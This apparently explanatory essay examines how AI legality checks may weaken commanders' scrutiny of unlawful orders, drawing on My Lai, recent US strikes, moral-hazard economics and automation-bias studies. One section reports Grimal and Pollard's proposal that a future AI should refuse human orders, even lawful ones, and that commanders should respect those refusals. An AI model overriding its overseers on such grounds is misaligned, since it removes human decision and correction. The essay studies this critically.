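# Moral hazard when commanders rely on AI to flag unlawful orders

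## The duty to refuse unlawful orders, and what an AI check adds

Armed forces depend on obedience, but the law limits it. A soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order, and an officer must not give one. Both duties assume that a person judges the order. Language models can now compare an order or a plan of attack with the law of war and report possible violations, which raises the question of how using them affects an officer's own judgment. A *legality check* is an AI function of this kind, and a *flag* is its warning that an order may be unlawful. *Silence* is the absence of a flag. It does not establish that the order is lawful, because the check may have lacked a fact or misread one.

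### My Lai and the duty to refuse

Military academies still teach the duty to refuse unlawful orders through the massacre at My Lai. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of C Company, 1st Battalion, 20th Infantry Regiment entered the Vietnamese village expecting an enemy unit. They found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people, according to Probasco and Jang (2025) in *Military AI*. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air and landed several times to help the villagers. He told Lieutenant William Calley, who was leading soldiers on the ground, that the villagers looked like civilians and that nobody had fired on the Americans. Calley told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to bring villagers out of a bunker, and told his crew to shoot if the American soldiers fired on him or the villagers.

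At his court-martial, Calley said he had followed the orders of his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina. Medina denied ordering the killing of civilians. The military judge instructed the panel that obedience would not excuse Calley if he knew the order was unlawful, or if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the circumstances. In 1971 the panel convicted him of murdering at least 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that this test was too strict for the least able soldiers, and that the court should ask whether a person of the most basic understanding would have known the order was unlawful. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973, over a dissent on this point. The majority reasoned that the wording made no difference because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam knew that he could not kill unresisting villagers.

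A *manifestly unlawful order* is an order of that sort, one whose illegality a person of ordinary sense would recognise without legal training. The threshold is high because the starting presumption favours the superior. American military law treats an order as lawful until someone shows otherwise, and a soldier who refuses does so at his or her own risk. Countries draw the line in different places. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only if the act is clearly unlawful, with Germany, where an order must also respect human dignity and be of use for the service. Between the plainly criminal order and the plainly lawful one lies a wide band of orders that break the law without looking as if they do. (Whether obedience, or a mistake about the law, can then excuse the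 soldier is a matter for the defences of superior orders and mistake of law.)

A manifestly unlawful order is by definition one that any sensible person can recognize without a machine. An AI legality check could still help in two ways. It could find violations in cases where common sense gives no answer, or it could interrupt people who fail to see an obvious violation because of anger, fear or deference. My Lai was a failure of the second kind, since nobody there lacked legal information and Thompson told Calley nothing that he could not see for himself.

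Commanders already rely on judge advocates, the lawyers who serve inside military commands, for legal warnings, as ABC17 News notes in an account of the law on AI and targeting. The lawyer advises, and the commander decides and answers for the decision. An AI legality check would take over some of the lawyer's work or add to it, but the commander would remain formally responsible.

### Receiving an order and issuing one

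Most commanders both receive orders from a higher headquarters and turn them into orders for others, often on the same day. A legality check serves a different purpose in each role.

An officer who receives an order can obey, question or refuse it. The legal test is whether the order is manifestly unlawful, and a wrong refusal can end in a court-martial. A flag from the AI helps an officer who would otherwise have to challenge a superior alone, because reporting that the system flagged the order is a smaller and safer step than accusing a colonel of ordering a crime. But if the AI does not flag the order, an officer with doubts has a reason to drop them, and the superior can cite the lack of a flag when a subordinate objects.

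An officer who issues an order must do more than avoid manifest crimes. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty rule on the subject, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An attack can breach this rule and still look unremarkable to everyone involved. An AI check therefore has more violations to find here than it does with manifest crimes, but it needs many more facts to find them.

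The facts that an AI legality check relies on come largely from the commander's own staff, who describe the target, estimate how many civilians are nearby and state the purpose of the strike. The check can only compare that description with the law, so a careless or dishonest description can keep it from flagging an unlawful order. A subordinate who receives a finished order has much less control over its wording and often knows little of the intelligence behind it. A mistaken flag delays the commander, who may lose the target, but it may lead the subordinate to refuse a lawful order and face charges.

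### Tool, coach and enforcer

How much a check changes an officer's conduct depends on what the check is allowed to do besides warn. To explore this, Probasco and Jang, a former naval officer and a philosopher at Georgetown University, imagine a "Thompson drone" in Thompson's place. It flies above a unit like Calley's, distinguishes unarmed civilians from fighters, and sends the soldiers its findings by text or synthetic voice. No such drone exists, though they consider it increasingly plausible. They use the example to separate three roles for military AI, using two questions.

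Systems differ partly in how much discretion they have over goals. A system with a narrow task set by people is a *tool*, such as a target recognition algorithm or a drone that only relays pictures. A system that can recommend which of several goals should come first is a *coach*. An alarm clock that rings is a tool, but it would be a coach if it recommended finding a job with a later start. The Thompson drone is a coach because its message to the lieutenant presents protecting civilians and destroying the enemy as competing goals and recommends which should come first.

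AI checks also differ in how free they leave the human to ignore them. Soldiers can disregard an AI that acts as a coach, but not one that acts as an *enforcer*, such as a drone that threatens to fire on them as Thompson's crew was ready to do. Probasco and Jang treat this as a spectrum. In the middle, a drone might record that the local commander ignored its warning and report this to a higher headquarters. The commander could still go ahead, but headquarters could then remove him from command.

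The sort of legality check that defence ministries might plausibly adopt is mainly a coach, meaning that it comments on the order as a whole and the officer can override it. A program that only looked up target coordinates on a list of protected sites would be closer to a tool. One that locked the weapon until a lawyer had cleared the flag would be an enforcer for as long as the lock held. Moral hazard is mainly a problem with coaches, because they leave the final judgment to the officer, who may stop making it. An enforcer leaves the officer little to neglect once it has stepped in, although officers might still grow careless about whatever it lets through. Probasco and Jang do not make this argument, but they urge military leaders to consider how AI will affect their people's independent decision making. They also concede that coaching could have failed at My Lai, where a local commander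 could have ignored the drone's message or shot the drone down.

Grimal and Pollard go much further towards enforcement. They argue that an "embodied artificial intelligence", a future machine whose decision-making is so advanced that it might at first seem conscious, should refuse some human orders. In their scheme, several independent systems each make one determination about an order. The machine keeps reassessing whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, and it also checks the order for human failings such as revenge or self-preservation. It should reject an order that shows such a failing, even if the order complies with the law of war. Grimal and Pollard also argue that the duty to take precautions will oblige future commanders to use these systems and respect their refusals, and they test the idea on the launch of nuclear weapons.

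Grimal and Pollard's main analogy is the anti-stall mechanism in an aircraft, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. The analogy is limited because a sensor can measure a stall, whereas the lawfulness of an attack depends on intentions, the value of the target and what the commander could have known. They note in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system grounded Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. They also acknowledge the objection of some legal scholars that disobeying an unlawful order takes agency and nuanced reasoning, which would rule out a machine equivalent. Their proposal remains a thought experiment about machines that nobody has built. It is useful mainly as the extreme case, in which the machine's refusal replaces the officer's.

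There is a practical reason to want a machine check well short of that. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, told a conference on the law of future war that throughout his career a lawyer had stood beside him at the mapboard when he made strike decisions. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports his warning that in a war of long-range missiles and robot swarms, commanders will not have even 30 seconds for such a discussion. In exercises, the Army had already cut the time from detecting a target to sending its data to the guns from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. Murray did not propose a legality check or any other solution, but such a check would fill the gap he described. However, a commander with no time to consult a lawyer also has no time to question a machine, so the absence of a flag would get the least scrutiny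 under the same time pressure that makes an automated check attractive.

### The GenAI.mil episode and the strike of 2 September 2025

In December 2025, the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, which Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) describes as a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* that within minutes of the launch, a user was already using it for something close to a legality check, which was unplanned. The user described a hypothetical commander who orders a missile strike on a boat he suspects of carrying drugs, then orders another missile to blow up two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and asked whether any of this violated department policy. The reply described the order to kill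 the survivors as "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey".

The sourcing is thin, consisting of a Reddit screenshot and one unnamed military source who spoke to Straight Arrow News. Press accounts differ on how the two are connected. Wilkins writes that the outlet followed up on the post by contacting the source, who had received a similar answer from the chatbot. The New Republic's *Pete Hegseth’s Own AI Bot Backfires on His Boat Strikes* says the source pointed the reporters to the Reddit thread, which would make the confirmation less independent. Neither account gives the full conversation or says how often anyone repeated the question.

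Even if the exchange is genuine, it shows less than the headlines implied, because the question was easy. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, so a model that had learned the manual's contents only had to recall it. The user had also told the model the facts that matter most, that the men were survivors and that the missile was meant to kill them. Officers who defend a real strike tend to dispute facts like these.

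The real strike was on 2 September 2025 in the Caribbean, at the start of an American campaign against boats that the government accuses of smuggling drugs. The first attack killed nine of the eleven people aboard. The other two clung to the capsized hull for about 45 minutes while an American aircraft filmed them, according to people who saw the video or heard the briefings (Turse, 2025, *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*). Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered a further attack, which killed both men. The New Republic attributes that order to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, but Hegseth said that Bradley gave it and "made the right call" (The Intercept, *Department of War Disputes Second Attack on Boat Strike Survivors Was a “Double-Tap”*).

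Officials have given several justifications. Castanet's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike* reports that, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the Associated Press, the military knew of the survivors and struck again to sink the vessel. TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed* cites Reuters' sources as saying that Bradley thought the cocaine aboard was keeping the wreck afloat and feared that someone might recover it. The White House cited self-defence. A US official told Turse that Bradley did not take the men's waving for a "two-arm surrender". Each explanation redescribes the killing of survivors as sinking a boat or stopping a threat. If the order had been entered as "destroy the remaining wreckage", a legality check might well have failed to flag it.

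Bradley did use a human legality check. Before the second attack, he asked his command's senior lawyer whether it would be lawful. Her exact answer is not public. A lawmaker who heard Bradley's classified briefing told Turse, on condition of anonymity, that by Bradley's account the lawyer considered the strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected. The command's spokesperson confirmed only that Bradley sought his lawyer's advice "and then made a decision".

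No inquiry has yet settled whether that decision was lawful. In December 2025 the Republican chairmen of both congressional armed services committees said they were satisfied and ended their oversight of the episode (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The senior Democrat on the Senate committee asked for an independent command investigation (*Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump’s Boat Strike Campaign*). The Pentagon's inspector general announced a review in May 2026, but only of whether the military followed its own targeting procedure. The review will not assess legality, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026), which puts the campaign's toll by late October at at least 240 dead in more than 70 strikes. The whole campaign rests on a legal memo that the government has so far kept secret, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of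 Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) by the ACLU, which is a litigant.

The United Nations special rapporteur Ben Saul concluded in September 2026 that the strikes amount to "serial extrajudicial killings". In November 2026, the House voted 211 to 204 to keep articles of impeachment against Hegseth off the floor. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* reports both the finding and the vote. Adam Smith, the Democrat about to take over the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to investigate the strikes, according to Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret war* (2026).

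### Moral hazard and the three charges

*Moral hazard*, a term from insurance, means taking less care because someone or something else bears part of the loss from a failure. A person insured against theft, for example, may lock the door less carefully. With legality checks, the concern is that an officer will examine orders less closely once a machine examines them too and part of the blame for a missed unlawful order can be placed on it. Critics can make three separate charges under this heading, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

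The objection that an AI check weakens the duty to refuse rests on the claim that officers will check less themselves. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gives commanders an AI legality check, so the evidence comes from aviation, medicine, target identification and laboratory games about delegation. The closest real case is the American missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that some staff had expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. If the officials are right, staff were reassured when Maven gave no warning, though it may never have been meant to give one.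 The case concerns old data rather than legal judgment, the officials are anonymous, and the full report is unpublished. The officials also blamed rushed planning and deep cuts in the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, so nobody can say how much of the failure was due to reliance on software.

Officers may also take less care because of *automation bias*, a failure of judgment in which they rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Unlike moral hazard, it can occur even when an officer expects to bear all the consequences of a mistake. Harsher penalties might therefore correct moral hazard but do little for an officer who sincerely trusts the machine. Checking less can also be reasonable if the machine is good enough at the checks the officer stops doing.

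The charge of shifted blame is that a missed violation moves responsibility from the commander towards the designers, the lawyers who approved the system or the machine itself. Minab is a partial example. Staff had counted on the software for a warning, but a spokesperson for its maker, Palantir, said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. Shifted blame can contribute to the weaker duty, because an officer who expects others to share the blame has less reason to look hard. It can also occur alone, since even a careful officer may escape deserved blame or take blame that belongs to a supplier.

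Laundering differs from carelessness because the commander knows or suspects that an act is unlawful, gets no warning from the AI check, and later presents the lack of a warning as approval. The commander may even choose the words entered into the system with great care. Human advice can be misused in the same way, and from outside, legal advice sought in good faith looks much like legal advice sought for cover. No public evidence shows whether the 2 September consultation was made in good faith or for cover.

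## When a second check makes the first one weaker

Economists first developed the theory of moral hazard for insurance and employment. It also shows when an officer who gains a second checker will review orders less carefully, and when that does harm.

### Insurance and unseen effort

In a 1963 essay on medical care, the economist Kenneth Arrow described moral hazard as a limit on what insurance can do. Insurance works best when the insured person has no control over the event, but people nearly always have some. A householder's carelessness makes a fire more likely, and in the extreme case the householder may commit arson. Insurers respond by making customers pay part of the bill. In medicine, they also depend on doctors to control claims by certifying that treatment is necessary. Arrow called this "a far from perfect check" because nobody controls the doctors, who may prescribe more to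 please their patients.

A commander who checks less because of the software is like an insured householder who becomes careless about fire. Using the software to make an unlawful act look lawful is more like committing arson for the insurance money.

Holmström (1979) argues in *Moral hazard and observability* that moral hazard arises because one party cannot see what the other does, and so cannot write it into a contract. His examples include insurance, employment and delegated decisions. In his model, an agent who dislikes effort works for a principal, who sees only the result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to work, while payment by result makes the agent carry the risk of bad luck, so the best available contract is a compromise between the two. In one worked example, a repairman puts in half the effort that the machine's owner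 would require if the owner could watch. Holmström also proved that any further information about the agent's conduct, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

Results are a particularly poor guide to how carefully a commander checks orders. Unlawful orders are rare and many never come to light, so a commander who checks none may go a whole career without a visible failure.

The problem changes again when several people share the work. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1981, published 1982) studied groups in which only the joint output is visible. If the members divide that output among themselves, each receives only part of what their own effort adds, so each does too little. Holmström's solution was a principal who runs a scheme in which rewards and penalties need not add up to what the team produced. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that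 this solution is reliable for members who are indifferent to risk, but not in general for those who dislike it.

Blame for a missed unlawful order raises the same problem. If an army divides a fixed amount of blame among the commander, the lawyer who approved the software and the company that built it, each has a reason to take less care than the full harm would justify. But two people can each be fully responsible for the same death, so the army can hold a designer accountable without blaming the commander any less.

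### When two checks catch less than one

A small model shows how much slackening it takes to do harm. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose an order is unlawful. Let v₀ be the chance that the officer catches it when working alone, and v₁ the chance once a legality check exists. Let m be the check's chance of catching an order that the officer has missed. Without the check, the violation gets through with probability 1 − v₀. With it, the officer and the check must both fail, so the pair does worse than the officer alone when

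(1 − v₁)(1 − m) > 1 − v₀

Suppose an officer catches 80% of unlawful orders alone but only 50% once an AI check exists, and the check flags a share m of unlawful orders. If m is 0.9, the share of violations that get through falls from 20% to 5% despite the officer's slackening. If m is 0.6, it stays at 20%, and if m is 0.3, it rises to 35%. The break-even value of m is (v₀ − v₁)/(1 − v₁), where v₀ and v₁ are the officer's catch rates without and with the check. An officer who slackens only from 80% to 70% therefore needs a check with an m of one third to break even. The model overstates the check's benefit in one respect, because it counts every flag as a catch although officers can ignore flags.

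A developer would more naturally report how the check performs on all orders, which is not the same as m. Overall accuracy can be almost meaningless. If 10 orders in 1,000 are unlawful, software that never raises a flag is right 99% of the time. The share of unlawful orders that the check flags can also mislead. Suppose the officer catches 50 of 100 unlawful orders, and the check flags all of those and 25 of the rest. The check has flagged 75%, which is above the break-even value of 60%. But that value applies to m, which is only 0.5, so 25 violations get through, compared with 20 when the officer works alone.

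The gap arises because officers and software can share blind spots. Both may rely on the same staff description of the target, and both may be better at recognizing textbook crimes than unusual ones. Engineers face the same problem with backup parts. They often multiply the failure rates of two parts to show that both will almost never fail together, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which they were not. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat the signs as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because the software in both produced too large a number.

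One solution Downer describes is to test the two parts as a single system. For a legality check, that means measuring m on the orders that officers miss while they have the check. Orders that officers miss when working alone are the wrong sample, because an officer who has become less careful will also miss easier orders, which the software may catch more often.

### Two reasons to look less

The fall from v₀ to v₁ still needs an explanation. Let e be the effort an officer puts into examining an order, v(e) the resulting chance of catching a violation, and c(e) the cost of the effort in time, fatigue and neglected work. Let L be the loss if an unlawful order goes through, scaled down to allow for how rarely orders are unlawful, and b the share of that loss that the officer expects to bear. The officer's expected cost is

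(1 − v(e))(1 − m)·b·L + c(e)

If extra effort brings diminishing returns or rising costs, it is worth making until

(1 − m)·b·L·v′(e) = c′(e)

where v′(e) is what the last bit of effort adds to the chance of detection, and c′(e) is what it adds to the cost.

A better check raises m, and a more forgiving system of blame lowers b. Both shrink the left side and lead the officer to check less, so an observer who saw only the officer's conduct could not tell which had happened. When m rises, an hour of checking prevents fewer violations than before. Even an officer who bore the whole loss would then spend some of that hour elsewhere, perhaps on verifying facts unavailable to the software. Reallocating effort this way is sensible as long as the officer has judged m correctly. (Overestimating it is a form of automation bias.) Moral hazard proper arises when b falls, since checking stays as useful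 as before and the officer does less of it only because someone else will bear the loss.

More invented numbers show the difference. Let v(e) equal e, let L be 80, and let effort cost 50e².

| Situation | Officer catches | Violations missed by both | Cost of effort | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, officer bears the whole loss | 80% | 20% | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Check with m = 0.5, officer bears the whole loss | 40% | 30% | 8 | 24 | 32 |
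| Same check, officer bears half the loss | 20% | 40% | 2 | 32 | 34 |

Introducing the check saves 24 in effort and adds 8 in losses, so the total falls by 16 even though more violations get through. Halving the officer's share then saves another 6 in effort but adds another 8 in losses, so the total rises by 2.

An army should not accept the result in the middle row, even though an insurer would. The officer there has done nothing foolish or selfish, yet 50% more unlawful orders have gone through. Few people would accept that trade of civilian lives for staff time, and it fits badly with a duty to take all feasible precautions. If the trade is unacceptable, the model's value for L is too low.

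The remedy depends on the cause. Where officers look less because they trust m, the armed forces need to measure it honestly and tell officers where the check is weak. If too many violations would still get through, they can require a minimum of human checking. Harsher penalties would also raise effort, but they would punish officers for relying on a tool their superiors told them to use. Where b, the officer's share of the loss, has fallen, better software won't fix this, because a higher m reduces the officer's effort further. The armed forces have to restore that share or, following Holmström, make the effort visible, for instance by requiring a written assessment before the officer sees the software's result.

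### Sagan on redundant safeguards

After the attacks of September 11, American authorities moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He argued that a backup can do harm through common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his argument at length.

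A common-mode error is a fault that makes all the components fail. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Boeing weighed these effects and concluded that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that one component induces in another from failures with a common outside cause. Yellman thinks that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Legality checks could suffer from both kinds of failure. Stale intelligence, an outside cause, can mislead both the officer and the software, which lowers m. The software would induce a failure in the officer's check if it restated an order in neutral language and the officer read only the restatement, which would lower v₁.

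Social shirking, in which people do less because they believe others will make up for it, is the mechanism closest to moral hazard. Sagan observed that safety engineers rarely study it because machine parts are unaware of one another, while people in an organisation know who else is checking. An AI legality check cannot slacken because an officer is also checking, but its developers might accept a weaker product because they expect the officer to catch its mistakes. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. The spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman only suspects that the number of reviewers contributed. Experiments on shared checking give better evidence than such anecdotes.

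Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard exists. Sagan uses it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had supported a postponement because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that a second O-ring, or seal, was there to hold if the first failed, but the cold weakened both. Others have blamed pressure to launch, or an engineering culture in which known risks had come to seem normal. Commanders face a similar danger if a check leads headquarters to approve strikes more freely. If the check cuts the share of unlawful orders missed from 20% to 5%, but four times as many unlawful orders reach this stage, the number missed stays the same.

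Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that no public data existed on how strong these effects are, and that Sagan's result for shirking depended on the arithmetic he had chosen. Sagan started with one guard who is 75% effective and assumed that each further guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that six guards achieve nothing. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, protection rises far above Sagan's peak and never collapses. Even on Sagan's assumption the second guard helps, because two guards who are each 60% effective and fail independently stop 84% of intruders. A legality check adds one checker rather than five, so the pair would do worse than the officer alone only if the officer slackened badly or m were poor.

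A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* gave a similar result. Shirking alone wasted guards without reducing security, but it made common-mode errors more damaging. That partly reflects his assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55% of its normal level.

Bunn added that a second checker can make the first one better. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay. A junior officer might likewise study an order more closely if an AI flag could support an objection. In that case v₁ exceeds v₀, and the check helps whatever the value of m.

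### Duty and incentives

Many officers would reject this way of thinking. They would say soldiers refuse to shoot prisoners because it is wrong, without weighing their own share of the loss against the effort required. On this view, treating care as something an army gets through incentives misdescribes the profession and may damage it.

For manifestly unlawful orders, the objection is largely right. The effort needed to check the orders did not cause the killings at My Lai. This is consistent with Holmström's 1979 economics article, which notes that the incentive problem disappears in the extreme case where people don't mind exerting effort up to a fixed limit and can't exert more.

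The model applies to orders whose illegality takes work to find, and even a dutiful officer has limited time for that work. An officer with twelve orders to review before dawn will probably reread only the three that the software flagged. Shifting effort this way isn't selfish, but the officer may still miss a violation among the other nine.

The model also covers duty, because a guilty conscience is part of the loss. An officer cannot pass that guilt to a software company, so b may stay high for a conscientious officer even when the rules spread the blame. But b will fall if working with a machine makes the officer feel less responsible.

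These economists also thought that people respond to more than money. Arrow took the free care that doctors gave to the poor as a sign that "social and ethical factors" mattered, and *Uncertain Times* (2003), a volume that revisits his essay, credits him with giving trust and morals key roles in medicine. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his move from models of pay for performance to a broader view in which firms make extensive use of nonfinancial incentives. Still, Arrow thought that the professional relationship between doctor and patient limited moral hazard only "to some extent", and there is no obvious reason to expect a commander's professional duty to limit it more.

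## How officers read a flag, and how they read its absence

Psychologists sort the mistakes people make with automated aids into two kinds. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the aid gave no warning, as when an officer issues an unlawful order because no flag appeared. A *commission error* is following the aid's wrong advice, as when an officer cancels a lawful strike because of a mistaken flag. Automation bias can lead to either. The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject an aid's correct advice, so an officer might dismiss a correct flag.

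Omission errors, in which officers miss a problem because the software did not flag it, are the main danger with legality checks. A mistaken flag at least makes someone look at the order again, and a lawyer can then clear it. Without a flag, the order goes out and nobody has a reason to reopen the file. Officers also can't tell whether the software found no conflict with the law or could not have detected one. A display that prints "no concerns found" adds to the problem, because officers may read the message as legal advice.

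### What 10,000 orders teach

Invented numbers show why officers might come to distrust flags and trust silence. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that a check catches 90% of unlawful orders and wrongly flags 2% of lawful ones. Over 10,000 orders, the results would look like this:

| | Flag | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Lawful orders | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
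| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 209 flags, or about 4%, are right, so an officer who looks into every flag will nearly always find nothing wrong and will probably start to treat flags as a nuisance. An officer who trusts the absence of a flag will be wrong about once in 9,800 cases, and may not hear about it when it happens.

Ignoring the flags would be a mistake. A flag raises the chance that an order is unlawful from one in 1,000 to one in 23. If a careful review always finds the violation, officers will find, on average, one unlawful order for every 23 flagged orders they review, compared with one for about every 9,800 unflagged orders.

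An officer who trusts the absence of a flag will usually be right, but mostly because unlawful orders are so rare. Of all orders, 99.9% are lawful, compared with 99.99% of those the check leaves unflagged. That average doesn't apply to an order that already looks doubtful. Suppose an officer thinks there is a one in five chance that an order is unlawful. If this check doesn't flag it, that chance should fall to about one in 40. But if the check catches only half of violations in that kind of order, the chance should fall only to about one in nine, which gives the officer little reason to go ahead.

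Developers could make flags more believable by having the software raise fewer of them, but it would then miss more violations. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.2% of lawful orders and catches 60% of unlawful ones. Nearly a quarter of its flags would be correct. But about one in 2,500 unflagged orders would be unlawful, and the software would miss four times as many violations as it would at a setting that catches 90%.

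### Missed events in simulated flight

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on omission errors in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment.

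Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events on the screen and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right, but the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

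Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on their screen.

Students who used the aid still did better than those who didn't, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84. But the aid alone was right on 88, so on balance the students' supervision added almost nothing to its accuracy.

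The students who used the aid were no better than the other group at keeping the symbol on the target, which counts against the charitable view that people who check less are moving their effort to where it does more good. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain why they relied on its silence. On average, they thought that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it while believing that it missed nearly one event in five, which suggests that telling officers how often a legality check fails may not be enough. In a second experiment, Skitka found that teaching people about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

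These students had only course credit at stake, and they were steering while they watched the gauges. Officers usually have more time to read an order and far more reason to care. But professional pilots also did badly in a similar test. Aviation Today reports that on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

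Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. If officers do the same, a commander who relied on the absence of a flag could later sincerely claim to have checked the target file, and an inquiry would need records to find out whether the claim was true.

### Cancers without a mark

Breast screening is a closer parallel to reviewing orders, because trained professionals look for something serious and rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and leaves the decision to the person reading them. An early evaluation found that one such program detected around 90% of cancers but placed about two marks per case on average, so nearly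 all of its marks were false alarms.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers do when the software fails. Half of their 60 cases had cancer. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking the wrong area in 11 and nothing in the other nine. Twenty British professionals who knew the software from a clinical trial saw its output and decided whether to recall each patient for more tests. They did so poorly that the researchers then asked 19 others to judge the same cases without the software.

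| Type of case | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference is for unmarked cancers, which readers with the software recalled less than half as often as readers without it. The false marks seem to have done little harm, since readers with the software correctly dismissed 92% of the healthy cases that had them. This is roughly what the invented example predicts for people with long experience of false alarms. They had learned to discount the marks and to treat an unmarked image as a sign that the patient was healthy. For healthy patients that was correct, and readers with the software did slightly better on those patients' unmarked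 images.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched an image with no marks less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something odd and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The makers designed the software to help readers find suspicious areas, not to judge whether those areas were cancer, so readers who reasoned in the second way were wrongly treating the absence of a mark as a diagnosis. An officer could make the same mistake by noticing something wrong with an order and then dropping the doubt because no flag appeared. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine's output indicates that a case is normal.

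The study probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the software was much worse on these cases than the readers had reason to expect. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the images, but excluding them still left a gap of 33% against 54%. Alberdi and colleagues also accept that relying on a clean image may be reasonable when the software raises so many false alarms.

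In the earlier clinical trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the software, and on average it made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found that the average hid two opposite effects. For the 44 less skilled readers, the software raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it cut detection of the 15 harder ones by 14.5 points. The analysis was exploratory, and the second effect was measured in only six readers. If the result carries over to legality checks, the best military lawyers could lose the most accuracy on the hardest orders, and a trial that reported only averages would not show this.

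### Prescriptions checked against rules

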